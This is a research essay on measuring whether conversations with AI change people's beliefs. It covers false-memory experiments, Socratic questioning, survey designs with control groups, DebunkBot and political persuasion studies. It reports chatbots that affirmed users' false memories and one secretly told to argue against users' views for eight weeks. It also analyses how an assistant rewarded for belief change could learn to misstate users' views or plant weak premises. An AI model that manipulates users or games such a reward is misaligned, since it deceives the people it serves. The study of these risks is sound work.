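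Misleading questions can also change what people believe they saw. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions, five of them misleading. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had come on foot. One group filled in a form, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a language model instructed to agree with whatever they said. If someone said yes to the camera, the model told them they were correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The table shows how many of the five possible false memories people had on average.

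| How people answered the misleading questions | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| On a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| To a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| To a language model that agreed with them | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories induced by the language model hadn't faded a week later, and people were still more confident in them than the group that hadn't been asked the misleading questions was in its own false memories. But that group's false memories had nearly doubled, perhaps through ordinary forgetting, so the gap between the groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. The study also can't separate the effect of the model's agreement from that of the detail it added, because the model supplied both. A reward for belief revision could encourage both, since an assistant would naturally welcome a concession and then elaborate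 on it.

People can acquire false beliefs about their own past. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children, and a significant minority of them came to believe it after first denying it.

### Real and well-founded are separate questions

A delayed follow-up outside the conversation can reveal that a user never meant a concession, but if the user's view did change, it can't show that the change came from a good reason. Someone who accepted a false answer on the tablet and still held the new view a week later had, by any ordinary test, really changed their mind, even though a trick caused the change.

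The false memories are easy to judge because the video shows that the robbers walked. Whether a government should ban under-16s from social media can't be checked this way, so a developer would have to ask how the user came to the new view and whether their reasons for it are good. A person asked to defend an altered answer may think of a sound argument they had never considered, and then the change is well-founded even though it began with a deception. It would help to know whether people keep their new opinions after learning about the trick, but Strandberg and colleagues revealed it only after the last survey, so they didn't test this.

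One reply is that all attitudes form partly in this way. Strandberg and colleagues argue that people partly work out their opinions when asked, using what they remember saying before as evidence. They don't regard their participants as irrational, and are encouraged that people can find reasons for views they hadn't held. Hall and colleagues add, about their survey in the park, that if an opinion counts as real only when its owner would notice its reversal, about half of Swedes have no real opinions on the most visible moral issues of the day.

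There is much truth in this, but it has limits. Answers that the tablet didn't alter hardly changed in a week, so people weren't forming their opinions from scratch each time. It is also usually sensible to rely on your past statements, because you usually did make them, for reasons you had at the time. When the record is false, that justification no longer holds, but the person doesn't know it. A user who trusts an assistant's inaccurate summary of their views has done nothing unreasonable, but a developer who rewards the assistant for the resulting change is rewarding it for supplying false evidence.

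## When do leading questions help a person think?

Leading questions can also be a good way to teach. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry how long a square's sides must be to double its area. The boy says twice as long. Socrates draws that square, and the boy works out that its area is four times the original. After the boy guesses wrong again, Socrates draws diagonals and leads him to the right answer with questions that mostly need only a number or a yes. Nearly all the questions are leading, but the boy can check each answer against the drawing instead of taking Socrates' word for it.

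Questions may also reach people who wouldn't listen to a lecture. A speaker in Plato's *Sophist* describes teachers who question people instead of scolding them, because a man who thinks he is wise will never want to learn about things he believes he is good at. He may still care if his own beliefs contradict each other, and he can discover this without learning any new facts or deferring to anyone, since he supplied the beliefs himself. An assistant that only used questions to help people find such contradictions would be hard to accuse of manipulation.

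### How Socratic refutation works

In the basic pattern Brown describes in *Socratic Methods*, someone makes a claim, Socrates gets them to agree to further premises, and he then shows that these premises entail that the claim is false. Haslanger's *Socratic Definition and the Elenchus* gives an example from Plato's *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro says that piety is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer. He agrees that piety is the same in every pious action, and that some pious actions have nothing to do with prosecuting anyone. So piety can't be prosecuting wrongdoers.

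The same thing could happen to our user, who gives the under-16s ban a credence of 0.80. Suppose the user also gives 0.90 to "the government should never take away something that some children rely on for friendship", and 0.95 to "some under-16s rely on social media for friendship". The chance that both premises are true is at least 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. Together they rule out the ban, so a consistent person can give it at most 0.15. The user has learned, without being tricked, that at least one of the three credences has to change.

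But the refutation doesn't show which belief has to change. The user could give up the ban, or could decide that "never" was too strong and lower their confidence in the first premise to 0.25 or less. Haslanger's example is someone who believes that Jones is the best chess player in town, that the best player always wins, and that Jones lost last night. Most people would give up the second belief and still think Jones is the best. A reward that measured only a fall in support for the ban would be zero if the user gave up the premise instead, although the user would have learned just as much.

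Socrates often acts as if he has proved a claim false, when he has only shown that it conflicts with other things the person said. The classicist Gregory Vlastos called this "the problem of the elenchus", from the Greek word for a test or refutation. He suggested that Socrates assumed that anyone with a false moral belief also has true beliefs that contradict it, and that Socrates's own beliefs were consistent after years of such arguments. It would follow that Socrates's beliefs were all true. Potter (1993), in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth*, objects that a person might discard the one true belief that contradicted a false one, and end up consistent but wrong. According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), Vlastos later conceded that his account of the method fits only one dialogue, the *Gorgias*.

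Other scholars think that Socrates only wanted to show people that they lacked knowledge. Brown's main worry is that this reading makes Socrates hard to tell apart from Euthydemus and Dionysodorus, two characters in Plato who refute people for sport. One reply is that those two exploit contradictions between words, while Socrates looks for contradictions between beliefs. An assistant that wins an argument by redefining "ban" is doing what Euthydemus and Dionysodorus do.

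### The rule against insincere answers

Socrates often insists that people say what they really believe. Davidson, in *Plato's Philosopher*, collects examples that Vlastos had noticed, including the plea to Callicles. When Protagoras offers to grant a point "if you wish", Socrates angrily refuses, because he wants to test Protagoras and himself, not an "if". The rule makes sense because a contradiction among claims nobody believes gives nobody a reason to change their mind. In the four-part score, the rule is an attempt to keep insincere expression at zero.

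Socrates doesn't always insist on sincere answers. Brown notes that he lets Protagoras, Callicles and Thrasymachus go along with parts of the argument without clearly agreeing. This may do little harm if he has already exposed a contradiction in what they sincerely said and is only letting them save face. It would do more harm in training, where the last and least sincere "yes" may be the one rewarded.

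### Adeimantus's complaint

Leading questions may not help a person think, even if the person answers sincerely. In Plato's *Republic*, Adeimantus tells Socrates that his listeners feel "led astray a little at each step" because they are less skilled at asking and answering questions. "These littles accumulate", and by the end their original views seem to have been overturned. He compares them to weak players of the board game draughts, whom a stronger player gradually traps until they have no move left. The listeners likewise run out of things to say, though Adeimantus thinks they are still in the right.

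This complaint has force because small doubts about each premise add up. Suppose an argument against the ban has ten premises, and the user sincerely gives each one a credence of 0.95. If the premises are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. An assistant that treats the ten yeses as certainties will present the conclusion as proved, when the premises support it only to about 0.60.

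A user who gives the ban a probability of 0.80 is still inconsistent, because a 0.60 chance that the argument is sound leaves at most 0.40 for the ban. But the longer the argument, the less the user has to take back to avoid its conclusion.

| Number of premises, each at 0.95 | Chance that all are true | Most the user can give the ban | Credence in each premise that would allow 0.80 for the ban |
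|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

To reject the conclusion of an argument with two premises, the user has to change their mind substantially about at least one of them, but with ten premises they only have to lower their confidence in each from 0.95 to 0.85, which few people could detect in themselves. It is therefore more reasonable to reject a conclusion without being able to find the mistake, as Callicles did, when the argument is long.

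Suppose a person holds each of ten premises with 0.95 confidence. Premises are rarely independent, so the chance that all ten are true could be anything from 0.50 to 0.95. How the questioner picks the premises may matter more. If the person holds 200 beliefs at 0.95 and is well calibrated, about ten of them are false. A questioner looking for a premise that leads to the wrong conclusion has about ten to choose from, and training could teach an assistant to find them.

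Anyone who has just lost an argument could also use Adeimantus's complaint as an excuse. Socrates doesn't answer it directly. When Adeimantus adds that philosophy makes even its best students useless, Socrates agrees and explains why with a parable instead of more questions.

### Does it work in practice?

Cognitive therapists use Socratic questioning to help clients examine distressing beliefs. Padesky (2019), in *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, argues that it should guide discovery rather than change clients' minds. She tells therapists to be a "humble parrot" and summarise only in the client's exact words, and to finish by asking how the new ideas fit with the client's original belief. These habits would keep a therapist from overstating the original belief or replacing it with a different claim. However, she also likes questions that assume some change, such as which of the ideas would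 be most helpful. That seems fair with clients who came to therapy because they wanted to change, but most chatbot users haven't asked for help changing.

The evidence from therapy is limited. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023) reports that Socratic questioning reduces depression from one session to the next, but finds no research on how patients are doing at the end of therapy. Patients can also feel less depressed without having better-founded beliefs.

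Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to a Socratic assistant in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*. Street epistemology is a way of asking people how they came to a belief and whether their reasons are reliable, without debating them. In an online survey, people rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and for each person the researchers picked one that the person had rated 6 or higher. One group then wrote down their reasons for believing it, and a second wrote down their reservations. A third chatted for about five minutes with Chip, a GPT-4 chatbot instructed to ask one question at a time and state no facts or opinions. A fourth wrote down reservations about an ordinary belief, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone then rated the same statement again, outside the chat.

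Belief fell significantly in all four groups, and no two groups differed significantly. Compared with the food group, ratings on the 0–10 scale fell by an extra 0.06 points in the chatbot group, 0.03 points among people who listed reasons and 0.30 points among people who listed reservations, after controlling for age, education, sex and race. So the chatbot did no better than a text box, though small differences are possible because the standard errors were about 0.16.

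No group skipped the task, so some of the fall could have happened anyway, since people chosen for their high ratings tend to give slightly lower ones the next time. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because ratings in a comparable control group in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Just the Facts* (2026) fell by only 1.4 points out of 100 after participants chatted about something unrelated. Demand effects are harder to rule out, because people doing the reservations task had to state what was "preventing you from fully endorsing" the theory, which presupposes that something was, and then give a new rating straight away.

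The result for food is the biggest problem for defenders of the method. If asking about reservations lowers confidence in ordinary beliefs about as much as in conspiracy theories, it may make people more doubtful without helping them tell what is true. Meyer and colleagues warn that chatbots could use reflection to weaken true beliefs too. Developers might most want to reach people who are most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, or who said it was extremely important that their view was accurate, but belief didn't fall significantly in either group.

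Trials that test Socratic assistants and measure beliefs separately still seem to be rare. *Resurrecting Socrates in the Age of AI* (2025) is a plan for testing a Socratic tutor, but the tutor helps students develop research questions. *Just the Facts* has no Socratic condition, but it does test how much an AI can change beliefs without evidence. Belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 10.9 points after an ordinary debunking conversation, and by 3.8 when the researchers told the model to persuade without facts or reasoned argument. That model differed from a Socratic assistant because it still told people the theory was false and relied more on stories. But the result suggests that most of the effect comes from information, which a chatbot limited to questions can supply only indirectly.

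Users' impressions are a poor guide to whether they have learned something. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), people rated a model that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than one that argued against it.

### Four tests for a questioner

Four conditions help to separate teaching from manufacturing a change of mind: the claim stays fixed, the person can refuse each premise, the person can restate the argument and its best objection, and the questioner would consider it a good result if the person's view did not change. Each condition can miss different problems. Chip's conversation with a participant whom Meyer and colleagues call Francis illustrates this. They discussed whether Jeffrey Epstein, the billionaire accused of running a sex-trafficking ring, was murdered.

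A test of whether a belief changed should normally use the same claim before and after. The survey said that Epstein "was murdered" to cover up his network's activities. Chip restated this as "possibly murdered", and Francis was comfortable with that. Francis soon said, without hedging, that nervous people "took him out", but Chip's closing summary again said "may have been murdered", and Francis approved it. A judge comparing the survey answer with the summary would find a softening that came entirely from Chip. The study avoided this error by asking about the original statement afterwards. Forbidding any rewording would be too strict, because good questions often show people that they put their view badly, but a reworded claim needs its own baseline.

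**Premises the person can refuse.** Chip asked whether Francis held any assumptions that the evidence didn't support. Francis said "No", and Chip moved on. Chip also asked how Francis would respond to evidence for the official cause of death. Francis would "have to admit it" if the proof was undeniable, which the summary described as a willingness to change view. Almost anyone would say the same about almost any belief, so being free to refuse meant little here. Checking for this freedom also misses Adeimantus's problem, since a person who can refuse each of ten premises may still accept too much. It would help to ask how confident they are that all ten are true together.

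Asking a person to restate the argument and its best objection can help show what they have understood. Chip wrote the summary and Francis replied "That's good", which reveals very little about what Francis had understood. Padesky would have had Francis write the summary. But an articulate person can restate an argument that never persuaded them, and someone with good reasons may express them badly. The exercise could also change the belief it is meant to examine, as seems to have happened to students who wrote arguments for an unpopular policy.

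**Accepting no change.** Francis got the code needed to finish the survey without conceding anything. But Chip's instructions were to guide people towards contradictions in their beliefs and to highlight "areas where I showed willingness to reconsider", not points on which a person had good reason to stand firm. This test doesn't work for questions with a known answer, because a geometry teacher shouldn't be content if the slave boy still thinks that doubling the sides doubles the area. A fairer test is whether the questioner would be just as pleased if the person kept the claim and gave up a weak premise instead. An assistant that is rewarded only when users turn against the ban fails even this test, however gently it asks.

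## How can belief change be measured outside the conversation?

The survey that Francis answered before and after talking to Chip used a fixed-proposition measure, in which someone other than the assistant asks the person to rate the same claim, in the same words, at two times. To get good evidence about an assistant, a developer also needs a comparison group and a later follow-up.

### A protocol in seven steps

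Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant changes what users think about banning under-16s from social media.

| Step | What happens | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | The user writes down the claim before the assistant's first message | Changed claim |
| 2. Approve | The user edits the sentence until it matches their view | Changed claim |
| 3. Lock | Nobody can alter the sentence afterwards | Changed claim |
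| 4. Rate | The user gives a credence from 0 to 100 on a form | Misstated baseline |
| 5. Randomise | Chance decides whether the assistant discusses the claim or an unrelated topic | Changes that would have happened anyway |
| 6. Re-ask | A separate questioner, who hasn't seen the dialogue, presents the same sentence | Changed claim, insincere expression |
| 7. Follow up | The same questioner asks both groups again weeks later | Insincere expression, short-lived changes |

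The claim needs careful wording before it is final. If the user writes "I think social media should be banned for under-16s," the developer can drop "I think", because the rating will express the doubt. A "might" inside the claim is worse, since someone can be 95% sure that social media might be harmful. People often accept inaccurate restatements of their views, so it is safer to have the user edit the claim than simply approve it. Many studies instead give everyone the same ready-made claim. That makes people easier to compare, but *Talk2AI* (2026), which followed 770 Italians through four rounds of conversations with AI, points out that such claims may not reflect what people originally thought.

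With both answers about p, the four-part score becomes much simpler. Write s₀(p) for the first rating and e₀ for the difference between that rating and the user's actual credence. The measured change is then

s₁(p) − s₀(p) = [c₁(p) − c₀(p)] + e₁ − e₀

The changed-claim term is gone, and the only remaining baseline error is the user's own, e₀. Someone who habitually says 95 when their credence is 0.80 will probably do so both times, in which case the two errors will cancel. Error caused by politeness after a long argument won't cancel, because it affects only e₁.

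A separate questioner can be as simple as a web form. The form should hide the user's earlier answer and tell users that the assistant won't see the new one. In Kelman's experiment, students agreed with a powerful speaker less when they thought he wouldn't see their answers. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots, used distractor questions. It also asked people to describe their experience in their own words so that the researchers could compare these accounts with the ratings.

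A user's interpretation of a statement can change even when its wording stays the same, so the developer should define terms such as "banned" before the first rating, or ask the user after the last rating what they took them to mean.

### What would have happened anyway?

Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 80.

| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the ban | 80 | 66 | −14 |
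| Discussed something unrelated | 80 | 76 | −4 |
| Effect of discussing the ban | | | −10 |

The people who talked about something else dropped by 4 points. Since chance decided who went into which group, those who discussed the ban would probably have dropped by about 4 without that conversation, so the conversation accounts for the other 10 points of their 14-point drop. Without the second group, the developer would credit the assistant with all 14.

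The control group may have dropped because of regression to the mean. Anybody's rating varies a little from one moment to the next, and a group selected for high ratings will include some people who happened to answer higher than usual. Their next answers will tend to be lower, even if nothing has happened in between. If the whole population averages m on both occasions, and r is the correlation between people's first and second answers, then people who first answer x will on average answer

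m + r(x − m)

the second time. With m = 60, r = 0.8 and x = 80, this is 60 + 0.8 × 20 = 76, which would explain the control group's entire drop. An assistant that argues against whatever the user believes will benefit from this effect whether it opposes the ban or supports it, because high ratings tend to fall and low ones tend to rise.

The same variation makes one user's change nearly useless as evidence of the conversation's effect. If ratings in the population have a standard deviation of 25, the second answers of people who started at 80 and discussed something unrelated will have a standard deviation of about 15 (25 × √(1 − 0.8²)). Assuming a normal distribution, about 34% of them will drop by at least 10 points. If discussing the ban lowers everyone's answer by a further 10 points, about 61% of people who started at 80 and discussed it will drop by that much. So more than half of the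 users who dropped by at least 10 points after discussing the ban would have done so after an unrelated conversation.

Averages vary much less. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect is about −14 to −6. A developer can therefore be confident that an assistant changes users' ratings, even without knowing which users it affected.

Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, looked at visitors to a public website who had chosen to argue with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory. Afterwards 61% were less certain of the theory, 23% gave the same rating and 17% were more certain, and individual changes ranged from −100 to +100. The site had no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change the chatbot caused. Some visitors were probably joking. Others may have clicked through without moving the slider, since it started at 50 and 3% of visitors gave a rating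 of 50 both times. A questionnaire can avoid these default answers by leaving the slider blank until the user moves it.

The control group doesn't remove every error. People who have just discussed the ban can guess which answer the assistant was steering them toward, while people who discussed dogs can't, so the −10 still includes any answers changed out of politeness. The follow-up a month later helps because users then have less reason to please the assistant. But some real changes fade too. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month, and the rest could just as easily have faded because people forgot the arguments as because they stopped answering politely. Both groups need the follow-up because a month of news about a ban could change anyone's opinion.

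### "Did this change your mind?"

Asking users directly whether the conversation changed their minds would be much cheaper. Pollsters often ask this kind of question. In a 2017 Alabama poll, 29 percent of voters said that allegations of sexual misconduct made them more likely to support Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Among evangelical Christians, more people answered "more likely" than "less likely".

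Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, think many of these voters meant they supported Moore anyway. The poll gave them no way to say so, and "more likely" was the closest answer. This is response substitution, in which people answer a question they would rather have been asked. Here they report how much they support Moore instead of how their support changed.

Graham and Coppock tested this with Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator from Minnesota who was little known outside his district. Participants read a short description of him that mentioned an accusation of sexual harassment. When asked how the accusation had affected them, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, and 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other participants, chosen at random, read the description either with or without the accusation and rated their support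 on a seven-point scale. The accusation made practically no difference to Democrats' support (0.02 points), presumably because they had little support for him to lose, but it lowered Republicans' support by about 2 points. The groups were small, with 53 Democrats and 37 Republicans answering the question about change, but their answers suggested that the accusation affected Democrats more, while the support ratings suggested that it affected Republicans more.

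If response substitution is the cause, people should report less change once they have had a chance to say how much they support someone. Asking for the level of support first did cut the share reporting any change, by about 10 percentage points overall. The reduction was 13.5 points among Democrats and 2.2 among independents, who probably had less of an opinion to express.

A user who supports a ban might therefore say that a conversation made them "more in favour" when they mean only that they are in favour. People also make the opposite mistake. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, mention an experiment on 965 students in which many of those whose answers had changed said that their opinions hadn't. Graham and Coppock also cite research showing that people remember their old attitudes as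 closer to their present ones than they were. A delta on r/ChangeMyView is also a self-reported change, so it is open to the same errors.

### Imagining the other world

Graham and Coppock propose a "counterfactual format", which asks two questions about a person's level of support instead of asking how much it changed. In our example, the first would be "How much do you support a ban?" and the second "How would you have answered if you hadn't had this conversation?" The difference between the answers is the user's own estimate of the conversation's effect.

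They compared both formats with randomised experiments on ten pieces of information, separately for Democrats and Republicans, for a total of 20 comparisons. The usual format got the direction of the effect wrong in 12 of them, no better than chance. The counterfactual format got it wrong in three. In two of those three, neither the counterfactual estimate nor the experimental one was distinguishable from zero, according to a later correction, *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021), Public Opinion Quarterly 85(1)*. Some of the true effects were so small that the direction found in the experiment may have been due to chance, but this applies equally to both formats.

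The counterfactual format still mismeasures the size of effects. For Cornish, it produced estimated losses of 0.49 points among Democrats and 1.07 among Republicans. The larger loss was correctly placed among Republicans, but one effect was overstated and the other was roughly halved. Graham and Coppock therefore treat the result as a measure of what people believe about their own change.

Donald Trump's felony conviction provided a harder test. On 30 May 2024, a New York jury convicted him of falsifying business records while political scientists were running a survey that re-interviewed the same people every four weeks. Some answered just before the verdict and others just after. The table shows three estimates of the conviction's effect among people who had said in the previous round that they would vote for Trump.

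| Method | Estimated effect on support for Trump |
|---|---|
| After the verdict: did it make you more or less likely to vote for him? | About +6 points |
| Before the verdict: how would you vote if he were found guilty, and if not guilty? | −8 to −10 points |
| Voting intentions of people interviewed just after the verdict, compared with just before | +1.5 points, not significant |

About 60% of these supporters said that the conviction had made them much more likely to vote for Trump, but they almost certainly didn't mean this literally. The counterfactual questions were more accurate, but they still predicted losses that didn't happen. About a tenth of supporters had said they would vote for him only if the jury acquitted him. In interviews before the verdict, support for him in this group was already about 29 points lower than among his other supporters, and the gap didn't grow afterwards.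 They seem to have been lukewarm supporters who used the hypothetical question to express their doubts, which is another example of response substitution.

The methods also estimate slightly different things. A voter who was 70% sure that the jury would convict might already have adjusted, leaving only 30% of the full effect to appear after the verdict. But the survey found no effect even among supporters who hadn't expected a conviction. The comparison may slightly understate how well the counterfactual format works, because these people had to predict their reaction, whereas a chatbot user would be looking back. *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?* (Barari, Coppock and colleagues, 2024) asked people to look back on an earlier federal indictment. Republicans said it had increased their support for Trump, but their counterfactual answers implied a small loss.

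The counterfactual format is worth using when nobody collected a rating before the conversation, but a developer who controls the chat window can nearly always collect one.

### DebunkBot

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known AI study to use most of the protocol. Its public version is the DebunkBot website that Dollman analysed. In two experiments, 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A random 60% of participants then had a conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against their theory. The rest talked to it about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. After three rounds of conversation,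 everyone rated the same sentence again.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the group that discussed the theory than in the control group in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Costello and colleagues had excluded anyone who started below 50, so some regression to the mean was likely. The effect was presumably small, since the control groups' ratings fell by only about 1% and 3%, and the comparison with the control group removes it in any case.

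Costello and colleagues asked participants again after ten days and after two months, and belief had not risen significantly. Dropouts can distort a follow-up, since people who resented the conversation may be the least willing to come back. To check for this, the researchers assumed that the 14% who didn't return had gone back to their original beliefs, and the estimated effect was still 12.7 points.

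The study differs from the protocol mainly in who wrote the claim. The researchers excluded 55 people from the first experiment, about one in 15 of those otherwise eligible, because their summaries were inaccurate. A bad summary couldn't have produced a change by itself, because people rated the same sentence both times. But keeping the wording fixed doesn't ensure that the sentence expresses the person's belief. Suppose a model summarises our user's view as "Social media should be banned for under-16s because it causes depression." Good evidence against the part about depression would lower the user's rating, but the user might still want a ban as much as before.

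Who writes the claim matters more if the measure is used as a training reward. GPT-4 Turbo gained nothing by writing a claim that was easy to refute, but a model trained on this reward could learn to add a doubtful "because" or "always" that it can refute later. The user, or a model that the reward doesn't affect, should write the claim instead.

Costello and colleagues could check how much of the effect came from their AI-written summaries. Before describing their own theory, participants in the first experiment had rated 15 standard conspiracy statements, and 303 people's theories closely resembled one of these. The effect was 12.0 points on the standard statements, compared with 16.8 on the summaries, so the summaries can't account for most of the result. They may not even account for the difference, since the 12.0 figure comes from only some of the participants and has a wide margin of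 error.

Politeness is harder to rule out. Participants gave their final ratings on a survey form rather than to the chatbot, but they did so in the same sitting and knew what the chatbot had been arguing for. The two-month follow-up provides some reassurance, as does a drop of about 3 points in belief in other conspiracy theories, which the conversation hadn't been about. The control group's belief in those theories rose by 1.6 points. Someone who only wanted to please the chatbot had less reason to change those answers, though a participant who had guessed the purpose of the study might have changed them too.

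### Asking after every message

Ratings taken only before and after a conversation can't show which message changed the person's mind. Moore and colleagues therefore repeated their 0–100 question after every message from the AI. In one part of the study, 84 people discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5 for four turns. An algorithm sorted their ratings into two patterns. Forty-four people moved an average of only 4 points in GPT-5's direction. The other 40 moved an average of 44 points, mostly early on, and then drifted partway back.

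Moore and colleagues set the algorithm to find two groups, so this result doesn't show that there are two kinds of people. They say the algorithm mainly separated those who moved a lot from those who didn't. The drift back is more interesting. Suppose our user's ratings go 80, 60, 63, 67, 70. A judge that stopped at the first reply would record a drop of 20, but the drop by the end is 10. The first argument may have surprised the user, who then thought of answers to it. If so, that would be a good reason to wait before asking for a rating.

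The study's main weakness is its control group of only nine people. GPT-5 supported the claim if a person's first rating was 50 or lower and opposed it otherwise, so any regression to the mean looked like persuasion. The control group rated one claim while discussing another, which could have shown how large this effect was if the group had been bigger. The groups that GPT-5 tried to persuade changed their ratings significantly more than the control group did, but nine people give only a rough estimate of how much ratings would have changed without persuasion.

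Repeated questions might also encourage people to keep their answers steady, as Moore and colleagues warn, and a question after every message reminds the user that someone is watching for a change. The best evidence on this comes from studies that asked people twice. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, found in six studies that asking people's opinions both before and after an experiment caused little or no bias. Jordan and colleagues then ran six experiments on 13,163 Americans, asking some of them twice and others only at the end, and found that asking beforehand made the effects slightly but consistently smaller.

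They still recommend asking beforehand in most cases, because it makes estimates much more precise. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, a researcher needs about 1,000 people if everyone answers only at the end, but 200 to 600 if everyone answers twice. The reduction depends on r, the correlation between the two answers, because adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required number by about 1 − r². If r = 0.8, that factor is 0.36, so about 360 people would be enough.

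Asking people to rate a belief five times in ten minutes may affect their answers more than asking twice. A developer could test this by asking a random half of users after every message and the other half only at the start and end, then comparing their final answers. If the final answers differ, the developer can use the turn-by-turn ratings to study how beliefs shift during a conversation and the start-and-end ratings to estimate the conversation's overall effect.

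### Actions and payments

People can say they have changed their minds without acting differently, so researchers sometimes measure what they do as well. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 and were then asked for two commitments, one in principle and one of money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) measured real donations to charity. Costello and colleagues asked only about intentions. People who had argued with the chatbot were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their conspiracy theory, but not significantly less willing to join a protest in support of it.

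Actions are an imperfect measure of belief. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, but its effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated. People can sign a petition they only half believe in because signing is easy, or not sign one they fully support because they are busy. Donations also depend on how much money people have.

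Measuring actions can also miss partial changes in belief. If our user wanted to write to their MP in support of a ban, the developer could check whether they still sent the letter. But a user whose credence had fallen from 0.80 to 0.66 would probably send it anyway, so the check would miss the change. Using real letters or petitions in an experiment also raises an ethical problem, because it interferes with real politics.

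Paying people for accuracy would be a more direct way to get candid ratings. Suppose the developer pays £10 × (1 − d²), where d is the gap between the user's rating of a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome (1 if the claim turns out to be true, 0 if false). A user with a credence of 0.80 who says 0.80 can expect £8.40. If they say 0.40 to be polite, they can expect only £6.80. Under this rule, people who want to maximise their expected payment always do best by giving their real credence.

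Nobody can pay out a bet on "social media should be banned for under-16s", because no event will settle it. Moore and colleagues had the same difficulty because most of their claims were subjective. In one part of their study, they instead had participants discuss a real decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job, hoping the participants would care enough to answer carefully. A developer could replace the claim about a ban with a forecast, such as whether most Australian 14-year-olds will still be using social media in 2028. But this would change the claim again, since a user could become more doubtful that a ban will work and still think it is right.

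## How much change do outside measurements find after AI conversations?

Surveys taken right after a conversation with a persuasive AI usually find a noticeable change in people's views on a fixed claim. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, had chatbots argue that immigrants living in the United States illegally should pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. Support was 20 percentage points higher than among people who had watched an unrelated video. A short video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5 points. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, champion debaters moved people by about 8 points on a 0–100 scale, and AI moved them by about 13.

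An assistant can also change opinions without being instructed to. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Compared with people who only recorded their own views, those who talked to a model instructed to say "not far enough" moved 0.96 points towards that answer on a 0–10 scale. A model instructed to say "too far" moved people 0.38 points the other way, and a model with no assigned side moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

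In all these studies, researchers paid people to have the conversation and questioned them within minutes. The effects in ordinary use could be quite different.

### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform and recruited American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group of 1,422 used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant.

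Everyone first rated three fixed statements about basic income. One of the ordinary groups then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn. Afterward, they all rated the same statements again.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the three statements, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
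| The same change in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for or against a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages about basic income | 54 words per conversation | 212 words |

The open argument had about ten times the effect of the hints, partly because only 60% of the stealth group had a conversation in which the assistant mentioned basic income. After five weeks the figure was a third, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to give the assistant more chances to bring it up.

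But missing the topic can't explain the whole gap. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. If the argument had worked as well on them as it did when made openly, the group would have moved by about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations, five times the actual figure. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 among those who heard it.

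In the day before the survey, about a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income. Among those in this group who heard the argument, the estimated effect was 0.14. This comparison is less reliable because who was in it depended on how people used the platform. Still, it suggests that much of the gap comes from how seldom people heard the argument, how briefly, and how long before the survey.

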